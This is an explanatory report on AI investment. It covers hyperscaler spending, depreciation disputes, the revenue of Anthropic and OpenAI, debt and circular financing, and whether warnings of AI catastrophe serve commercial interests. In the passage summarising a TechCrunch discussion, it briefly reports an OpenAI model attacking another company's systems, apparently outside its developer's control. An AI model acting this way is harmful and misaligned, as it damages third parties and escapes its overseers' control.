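# Whether exaggerated promises sustain AI investment, and whether warnings of AI danger serve commercial and fiscal interests

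## What is being claimed about AI money and AI warnings?

Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). Several of those companies' leaders also say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Critics say that exaggerated promises of what AI will do keep the investment coming, and that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, as advertising, as a way to shape regulation or as a claim on public money. These two charges often appear in the same article, although different evidence bears on each.

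The argument reached a very large public after Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers. He had spent three years doing research there and at its chief rival, OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). He posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*) and gave up his equity to leave (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026).

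Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports the critics' reply that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies. The Axios journalists thought it reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models, but conceded that outsiders could not check such vague warnings.

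The timing added to the suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. On 26 October Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed its S-1, the document a company gives the US securities regulator before such a sale, with legal liability for misstatements. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that trading began on 19 November, which was about ten weeks after the resignation.

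### An older charge

Critics already had the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, introduced in 2021. It appeared in his post *You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, which Vice later took up under the same title. He meant criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by presenting them as dangers. For example, a critic who warns that an app will control everyone's mind accepts the claim that the app works.

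*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers say, describes a case from European law. Campaigners wanted the EU's AI Act to ban "emotion AI", software sold as able to read people's feelings. Early drafts focused on the mass manipulation of emotions, which would require very powerful software. Advocates then shifted the discussion to the harm caused by existing, unreliable products.

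Vinsel aimed his term at critics of technology. By 2026 writers were applying it to the industry's own staff, as Richard Seymour does in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Two public letters in 2023 linked these two uses. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and neglected harm the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes this dispute in detail. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics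 and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading AI companies signed too, alongside academics and politicians who had no shares in those companies.

No pause followed, and investment grew enormously. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, emphasizes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI between the 2023 warnings and Coxon's. This shows that the warnings did not frighten investors away, but leaves open whether they attracted any. Calling the warnings "marketing" tends to obscure that difference.

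### Effect, motive and truth

Someone who calls a warning of extinction "just marketing" may mean that the warning benefits the company, that the company or its staff issue the warning to get that benefit, or that the danger is not real.

Coxon's post shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a fund manager read it, concluded that Anthropic must own extraordinary technology, and bought shares in November. The warning would then have helped the company. Her purchase could not tell anyone why Coxon wrote the post, and it has no bearing on whether a future system will escape human control. Now suppose that the danger is real. A publicity department could still exploit it. If the danger is imaginary, Coxon could still believe in it. Even a leaked memo proving that Anthropic had planned the whole affair would settle only the motive, since a cynical campaign can fail and a cynic can be right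 by accident. (Such a memo would be a good reason to stop taking the company's word. It would leave untouched any evidence that outsiders can check for themselves.)

Published critics combine the three in different ways. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he thinks they are mistaken, because in his view a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He holds that their mistake still advertises the industry. Serazio, whose headline also refers to a sales pitch, allows that the risk may be real and says that the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". ifeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch discussion in which the editor Kirsten Korosec argued that the companies may be showing off their models' abilities without meaning to. Her colleague Sean O'Kane doubted that the recent incidents looked like polished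 publicity. He suggested that when an OpenAI model attacks another company's systems, it is more likely that OpenAI did not have it under control. All but O'Kane agree that the warnings help to promote AI, but they agree on little else.

How could a warning bring in money? Bristow and colleagues list several routes, among them publicity, investment, distraction and regulation.

- A warning can serve as a sign of capability, because only a very powerful system could be that dangerous.
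- It can distract from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.
- It can lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small rival cannot.
- It can support a claim on public money, if a government comes to see AI as a danger that it must master before another country does.

Some of these possibilities can backfire. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that fear may lead to strict rules for the company that spread it. They also set out the premises of the distraction argument. According to that argument, talk of extinction raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future, all of which draws attention away from present harm. They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative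 AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They argue for a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT produced both the investment and the worry.

That objection is fair against anyone who treats the two trends as cause and effect, but the authors do not test their own explanation either. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter. People on every side of the dispute have interests of this kind.

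### Who pays whom

Both charges are about money moving between a few parties. Chip makers, Nvidia above all, sell the processors. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run very large cloud data centres. They use some of the computing power themselves and rent out the rest. Frontier developers rent it to train their models and answer users' requests, and they sell access to those models to customers ranging from individual subscribers to large firms. Some companies have several roles. Alphabet, for example, is a hyperscaler and also owns Google DeepMind, a frontier developer.

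Customers do not yet pay enough to fund this chain. The large AI developers need outside investment because even massive revenue is not keeping pace with their spending, according to Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026). Investors fill part of the gap by buying shares. Before its public sale, Anthropic had raised $65 billion in one private round that valued the company at $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026). Lenders fill another part by buying the hyperscalers' bonds or financing data centres directly. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows the money and owns the building, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. Most of the debt then stays off the hyperscaler's books.

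Governments regulate chips, models and share sales, buy AI services, and can subsidise or tax the industry. The US government also has a stake in the outcome, because the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

### The financial terms

A hypothetical cloud company can illustrate most of the terms. It spends $10 billion this year on servers that it expects to use for five years. This is capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on assets that last for years. Accountants spread the cost over the servers' expected life, subtracting $2 billion from profit each year, and call that yearly share depreciation. If the company's operations bring in $9 billion in cash, its profit is $7 billion before tax and interest. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex, is minus $1 billion. So the company reports a profit but still has to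 draw on savings or borrow.

The profit also depends on a guess about how long the servers will last. If they are obsolete after three years, depreciation is about $3.3 billion a year and the profit falls to $5.7 billion, although this year's cash is unchanged. The hyperscalers' real figures are moving toward the example. They spent roughly $380 billion on capex in 2025, and Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) forecast about double that in 2026, enough to put capex on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

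Young companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Multiplying by four gives a run rate of $68 billion, though the company had never earned that much in a calendar year. As a forecast, that figure may well be too low, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown more than twelvefold in a year, whereas a run rate would be too high a forecast for a company that was losing customers.

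A compute commitment is a contract that requires a company to pay for computing capacity in future years. A developer that signs up for $5 billion a year over six years owes $30 billion, even if its customers leave in the second year.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chip maker puts $10 billion into a developer and the developer buys $8 billion of its chips, the chip maker records $8 billion in sales funded by its own money. The chips are real, and the developer may later earn the money back from outside customers, but until it does, the sales figure is weak evidence of demand. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described such deals in its 2026 annual report, and Quartz (2026) lists both chip makers and hyperscalers among the suppliers that take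 stakes in AI developers. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), the BIS complained that companies typically disclose the terms poorly. A supplier can also offer guarantees instead of cash. Nvidia was reportedly discussing guarantees of almost $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project, according to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026).

A bubble here means prices or investment above what the best available forecast of future income justifies. If a data centre is worth $6 billion today on the best forecast and buyers pay $10 billion, that is a bubble, whatever happens next. A later crash does not prove there was a bubble, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

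### What the charge about promises contains

The journalist Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press says the trillions going into AI both require hype and cause it. As an example, he plays a clip of Elon Musk, who expects AI to be smarter than any human by the end of the year, or the next year at the latest.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype from the "deep hype" around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. He argues that ordinary hype soon leads to disappointment, because people can see whether the product works. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Almost nobody can check such a promise now, so it can hold attention and investment for far longer. Venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope of very large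 returns, suits such promises because it does not expect early profits.

The theory combines three claims that need separate tests: that the promises are exaggerated, that investors believe them, and that investment would fall without them. Dated promises such as Musk's can be tested for exaggeration directly, by looking at what the systems can do when the date arrives. Belsunces Gonçalves largely takes the exaggeration for granted. He relies on statements by AGI's promoters, which are a good record of what investors heard but poor evidence of what they believed.

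What investors believe is harder to establish than it looks, because people buy shares for many reasons. Belsunces Gonçalves himself mentions the fear of missing out, which can lead an investor with no settled view about AGI to buy. Another investor may privately dismiss everything Musk says but buy because she expects to sell at a higher price next year.

The claim that investment would fall without the promises is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how much investors would have spent if executives had promised less. It could be false even if the other two claims are true, since investors might believe an exaggerated promise but have invested the same amount based on sales alone. It could also be true if the promises are accurate, in which case investment would depend on promises without anyone being deceived. The answer depends largely on how much of the spending sales could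 support by themselves. An investor who expects revenue from ordinary customers to cover the cost of the data centres does not need a promise about superhuman machines.

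## How much revenue would the spending need, and how much is there?

The revenue that data centres must earn from ordinary sales depends on how much companies spend, how many years the equipment earns money and how much of that revenue remains after running costs. Companies publish their spending but are much vaguer about the other two.

Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company statements collected by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The four could spend about $740 billion in total. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI, may spend up to $88 billion more.

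The plans were far smaller a year earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), records that Amazon meant to spend over $100 billion in 2025, Microsoft about $80 billion in its fiscal year to June, and Alphabet $75 billion. The hyperscalers' total for 2025 was roughly $380 billion.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft assigned nearly all of its $80 billion to AI data centres. Amazon's chief executive said the "vast majority" of its budget would go to AI, but the company also builds warehouses. Alphabet said only that most of the money would go to servers and data centres, which also run its search engine and YouTube. Since none of these companies publishes an exact split, the calculation below treats all $740 billion as AI spending. This overstates the revenue AI has to bring in, and if a tenth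 of the money is for other things, the required revenue falls by a tenth.

The spending already exceeds the cash that most of these companies generate. Of the five that Quiroz-Gutierrez lists, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow had been $24.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*.

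### What one year's spending has to earn

Suppose a company buys a server for $1,000, expects it to last five years and wants a return of 10 percent a year. It needs $264 a year, the same amount a bank would charge on a five-year loan at 10 percent. Economists call that fraction, 0.264, the capital recovery factor (CRF). If r is the return and n the number of years, then

CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

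The server has to bring in more than $264, because the company also pays for electricity, repairs and staff. Let m be the cash margin, the share of revenue that remains after those costs. For an outlay K, the revenue R needed each year is

R = K × CRF / m

With a cash margin of 60 percent, the $1,000 server needs revenue of $440 a year.

Applying this to the $740 billion requires dividing the money between servers and longer-lived assets. Alphabet spends around 60 percent of its budget on servers and 40 percent on data centres and networking equipment, according to a July research note from S&P Global (2026). If the other three companies do the same, servers account for $444 billion and longer-lived assets for $296 billion. The table assumes that the longer-lived assets last 20 years, that investors want a 10 percent return and that the cash margin is 60 percent.

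| Assumption about servers | Yearly payment for servers | Yearly payment for buildings | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five years, steady income | $117 billion | $35 billion | $253 billion |
| Last three years, steady income | $179 billion | $35 billion | $356 billion |
| Last five years, income falls 30 percent a year | $198 billion (first year) | $35 billion | $388 billion (first year) |

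Several of these assumptions are debatable. The "buildings" money includes networking equipment, which does not last 20 years. Moving a quarter of that money into the five-year group would raise the $253 billion to about $271 billion. Requiring a return of 5 percent instead of 10 would lower the original $253 billion to about $211 billion.

The cash margin is harder to check. In a May note, S&P Global (2026) put the operating margin of Google Cloud, Alphabet's cloud business, at 32.9 percent for the first quarter of 2026. This is after depreciation, so the cash margin must be higher. It would be 60 percent if depreciation were 27 percent of revenue. The revenue required would be $304 billion at a cash margin of 50 percent and $217 billion at 70 percent.

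These sums cover only the equipment bought in 2026. On the same assumptions, the $380 billion spent in 2025 requires another $130 billion a year, bringing the annual total for both years' spending to $383 billion. Five years of spending at the 2026 level would require almost $1.3 trillion a year by the fifth year.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Cutting the servers' assumed life from five years to three adds about $100 billion to the revenue needed each year. That assumption also affects reported profits, and companies set it themselves, within accounting rules.

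In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft were spreading the cost of servers over as much as six years, and Meta over five and a half. All three had lengthened their estimates of how long servers last since 2020. Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five in 2025, because AI was making technology change faster. Spread evenly over six years, $444 billion of servers costs $74 billion a year in depreciation. Over three years it costs $148 billion a year, which lowers yearly profit by $74 billion.

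Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the large technology companies in November 2025 of inflating their profits by assuming long lifetimes for their chips. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that companies should not lengthen the expected life of their old chips when Nvidia releases better ones every two or three years. Burry had disclosed bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed with him. Nvidia, which had the opposite interest, replied that its customers' estimates of four to six years reflected how long chips stay in use, and that its chips from 2020 were still in heavy use.

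Both could be right about their facts. A chip from 2020 can still run all day but earn much less than it used to, because customers will not pay the old price when a newer chip does the same work more cheaply. The table's last row shows that a server that lasts five years but loses 30 percent of its income each year has to earn more in its first year than one that brings in a steady income for three years and then fails. Nvidia's evidence about how long chips stay in use therefore does not settle whether they pay for themselves.

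Carpinelli and her co-authors think some of these worries are overstated, because in their estimate a data centre pays for itself in about a year. Their estimate is for a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Installing the rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling. The large cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. By the formula above, a rack whose servers last five years would need to earn only about $1.6 million a year. If owners really collect four times that, the argument about lifetimes hardly matters, because even a rack that became obsolete after three years would already have paid for itself.

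The calculation's weak point is the rent, which is based on quoted prices and assumes that customers rent the rack all year. But large customers negotiate long contracts, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice costs it "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year agreements.

The reported totals do not fit a one-year payback either. By the economists' own count, the three largest public clouds took in about $350 billion over four quarters, and conventional services such as web hosting probably made up most of that. To recoup the $380 billion spent in 2025 within a year, the new investment would have had to bring in more than all of that cloud revenue. Part of the gap exists because unfinished data centres earn nothing and companies keep much of their computing power for their own use. Even so, the real payback period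 is probably well over a year.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

The S-1 gave outsiders their first audited view of Anthropic's accounts. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited but carry the same legal liability. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing's third-quarter figure of $16.956 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion Anthropic had earlier shown investors.

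Anthropic's costs grew more slowly than its sales until the summer. It spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

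Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result that leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. By this measure, its profit was 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, down from 19 percent in the second. Leaving out the donation charges is reasonable for judging the business, but leaving out staff shares is more generous because they dilute every other owner's stake.

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a much larger loss of $104 billion, on revenue of $33.2 billion, over the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of the loss came from an accounting adjustment on debt that investors could exchange for Anthropic shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed them, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

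Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore calls Anthropic profitable and points to the $3.9 billion in cash its operations generated in the first half of the year. That is a better guide than the $104 billion, though it covers only six months and predates the third-quarter loss. He also notes that Anthropic still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its past operations have used little of its investors' money. But it has committed to future spending of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

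OpenAI has delayed any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion that year.

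| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 | 15 percent | −109 percent |

The negative margin means that OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in. That was down from $1.50 in the second quarter, but because sales had grown, the total loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's adjusted figure also leaves out staff shares, which cost a further $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to the Chinese financial news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

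The two revenue figures are not quite comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep a share. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude, Anthropic's model, through such a partner, and the partner keeps $20. Anthropic counts the full $100. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, which in this example would be $80. This difference makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is, but doesn't affect either company's profit. Before the S-1 appeared, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators would look closely at this accounting choice.

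Both companies also quote run rates, or annualised revenue, which critics often treat as hype. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice what the company had earned that year, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic then earned more than three times the $9 billion in the next nine months, so the run rate was far too low as a forecast. OpenAI, by contrast, reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

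### Cloud revenue, and counting the same money twice

The data centres' owners mostly earn their money from cloud services rather than directly from the developers' customers, and that cloud revenue is growing fast. Google Cloud's profit and margin for the first quarter of 2026 imply sales of about $20 billion, and its sales in the following quarter were 82 percent higher than a year earlier, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Its backlog of signed but undelivered orders rose from $155 billion in the autumn of 2025 to $514 billion in mid-2026.

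Adding these sales to those of Anthropic and OpenAI and comparing the sum with the required $253 billion would count some of the money twice. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $48 of it for computing, the two companies together report $148 in revenue, but only $100 has come in from outside. One such payment became public through SpaceX's share filing. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX can report that $15 billion a year as revenue, although Anthropic has already reported whatever part of it came from its customers.

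Adding up only what final customers pay avoids double counting. Counting only cloud revenue does too, but it can mislead because a developer may be paying with its investors' money, as OpenAI did in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, or more than $16 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI's total revenue was $13 billion. These were real sales for Microsoft, but OpenAI's revenue could not have covered at least $3 billion of them, so that portion is not evidence that people will pay for AI. In practice the shortfall was larger, since OpenAI also had to pay staff and other suppliers.

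Backlog figures need the same care. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, equal to nearly a quarter of Google's mid-2026 backlog. If Anthropic lost its own customers, such orders would be worth much less than they seem.

### How far apart are the two figures?

The combined third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, multiplied by four, is $108 billion a year. The data centres bought in 2025 and 2026 need about $383 billion a year in revenue if servers last five years, and about $540 billion if they last three.

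The true gap could be smaller than that because Google, Microsoft and others also sell their own AI products and use the same machines to serve conventional cloud customers. Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own apps, so its return would come largely as higher advertising income, which nobody outside the company can separate from the rest. The gap could also be larger, because developers have to pay their own staff and so cannot pass on everything they earn. If they passed on half of their $108 billion, the owners of the data centres would receive $54 billion a year of customers' money.

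Zitron thinks these finances clearly show a bubble. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026), he writes that the industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars "to make single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day". This was already wrong about revenue when he published it in October 2026, since Anthropic alone had taken in $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It is harder to fault as a claim about the developers' profits, because Anthropic's adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion in its best quarter and OpenAI lost several times as much.

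Growth could close the gap quickly. The two developers' combined revenue rose by 48 percent between the second and third quarters. At that pace it would pass $383 billion a year before the end of 2027. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly by a lot, and the required revenue could rise too. Several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would add about $340 billion to the yearly requirement. Whether the investment pays off therefore depends less on the size of the gap on any one date than on whether sales keep growing faster than spending, as they did over the past year.

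### How earlier estimates have fared

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the best-known estimate in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024. He started from Nvidia's expected sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again to $600 billion so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50 percent. The $600 billion is the revenue needed to pay back the investment, though people often quote it as a yearly target. For the $300 billion outlay, the formula used here gives about $103 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI alone reached that level in the third quarter of 2026, but by then the industry was spending more than twice as much as in 2024.

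In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that by 2030 the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion a year to pay for its computing power, and that it would fall $800 billion short even if companies reinvested what AI saved them. Bain's figure is much larger than Cahn's because Bain assumed spending of about $500 billion every year. If spending continued at that rate until the oldest buildings wore out, the formula would give about $1.4 trillion a year. The forecast can't be checked until 2030, but its spending assumption already looks low because four companies alone spent more than $500 billion in 2026.

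In November 2025 analysts at JPMorgan calculated that a 10 percent return on the AI investment expected through 2030 would require about $650 billion in revenue every year, indefinitely, or roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user. Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was less than 3 percent of that annual sum. By the third quarter of 2026 their revenue was running at about a sixth of it.

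## Who lends and invests the money, and who loses if demand falls short?

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, so their own shareholders would have carried the loss if a data centre had earned too little. In 2025, AI companies' investment outgrew the cash they generated, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). Companies such as Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they generate, so many more people stand to lose money if demand falls short.

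Some of the outside money comes from selling new shares. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. New shares dilute the existing owners' stake, but the company never has to repay the money, so it cannot default on it.

AI debt is growing much faster than it was. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Among non-financial companies with good credit ratings, this kind of borrowing made up about 31 percent of new debt in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers' AI bonds alone to exceed $305 billion this year, more than twice last year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and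 Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

### How each arrangement moves the loss

A company that issues an ordinary bond promises to repay it from all its income. If Meta builds a data centre with bond money and nobody uses it, Meta still has to pay the bondholders from its advertising revenue. The bondholders lose money only if the whole company gets into trouble. Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and very high credit ratings, so that is unlikely for now.

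A technology company can share the possible loss with outside investors by having a separate company own the data centre. In October 2025 Meta announced this arrangement for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana that was expected to cost $27 billion. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the company that owns the site, and Meta kept 20 percent. Bond investors lent much of the money. Meta rents the site on a lease that it can end or renew after four years. To reassure the lenders, Meta also promised to make a payment, up to a limit, if it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount. This promise is called a residual value guarantee.

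Suppose a simpler project of this kind costs $10 billion. Lenders provide $8 billion and outside owners provide $2 billion. Demand falls short, and by the time the technology company could leave, the data centre is worth only $6 billion. If we ignore the rent and any debt already repaid, the $4 billion loss is divided as follows.

| Arrangement | Technology company loses | Outside owners lose | Lenders lose |
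|---|---|---|---|
| It built with its own cash or bonds | $4 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| It signed a lease that it cannot leave | $4 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| It can leave, but guaranteed a value of $8 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| It can leave and guaranteed nothing | Nothing | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A lease the company cannot cancel therefore exposes it as much as a bond would, although the debt may be on another party's books. The Fed tried to measure such commitments at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Besides roughly $800 billion of ordinary debt, it found over $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

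These sums overstate the burden in one respect, because the Fed added up future payments without discounting them. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, but at 6 percent interest it equals a debt of about $9.7 billion today. The payments would also buy something useful, since the companies will need many of these buildings anyway. Still, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed concluded that large technology companies could end up absorbing weaker firms' losses and are more exposed than their own balance sheets suggest.

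Other investors hold the riskier debt. They include life insurers, funds that buy low-rated bonds, and business development companies, which raise money from investors and lend it to smaller firms. Some of this debt is private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly and that don't trade on public markets. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

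Some of the money in these funds belongs to pension savers and insurance customers, who may find it hard to withdraw. The New Arab reported that by April 2026, Blue Owl, Blackstone and several other managers had limited withdrawals from private credit funds. Investors feared that loans in general were getting worse, so the episode is weak evidence about data centres, but it shows that managers may limit withdrawals when many people want to leave such a fund at once.

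Lenders also risk financing assets that become outdated before the loans are repaid. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, and most of it has paid for buildings rather than chips. The Bank of England points out that a building can become outdated too, if it cannot power or cool the newest chips. Chips are harder to finance because few lenders want to make the short loans that would match a chip's life. JPMorgan analysts think AI companies may need over $2 trillion for chips in the next five years.

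### What the bond market thinks

Lenders can quickly lose confidence in an AI company. In October 2026, CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices, meaning investors saw a serious risk of default. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026) reports that nearly half of the bonds that financed data-centre projects this year were rated "junk". Trading in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, more than quadrupled for major AI companies between July and September.

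Branko Marcetic, writing in Jacobin, treats these trades as proof that the industry's finances do not add up, because the traders have their own money at risk. Bond prices are better evidence than opinions, but they also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Government bond yields had risen to their highest levels in more than 20 years, and rising yields lower the price of almost every existing bond. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) quotes the strategist Dan Greenhaus calling CoreWeave's unsecured debt "the riskier of the riskier AI buildout play".

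The wider market was calmer. The premium that companies with good ratings paid over the government's interest rate had risen little since the spring, and the premium for all corporate bonds remained below its long-run median, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Fed's findings (樊, 2026). So in October lenders had doubts about the weakest AI borrowers but were still lending cheaply to the strongest.

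### When the supplier pays the customer

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer uses the money to buy chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back but has spent $2.5 billion on production, so it has $2.5 billion less cash than it started with. But its accounts show $10 billion of sales and a profit of $7.5 billion before other costs. It holds shares in the developer instead of cash.

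The value of those shares depends on whether the developer finds its own customers. If it does, the chip maker has made a real profit, received in shares. If the developer fails, the shares become worthless and the chip maker loses the $2.5 billion the chips cost it. The loss is larger if chips are scarce, because another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them.

People outside the deal face the greater danger. If investors expect the $7.5 billion of profit to recur every year and value the chip maker at 25 times its profit, that one customer adds about $188 billion to the chip maker's market value. A pension fund that buys at that price can lose far more than the chip maker spent making the chips.

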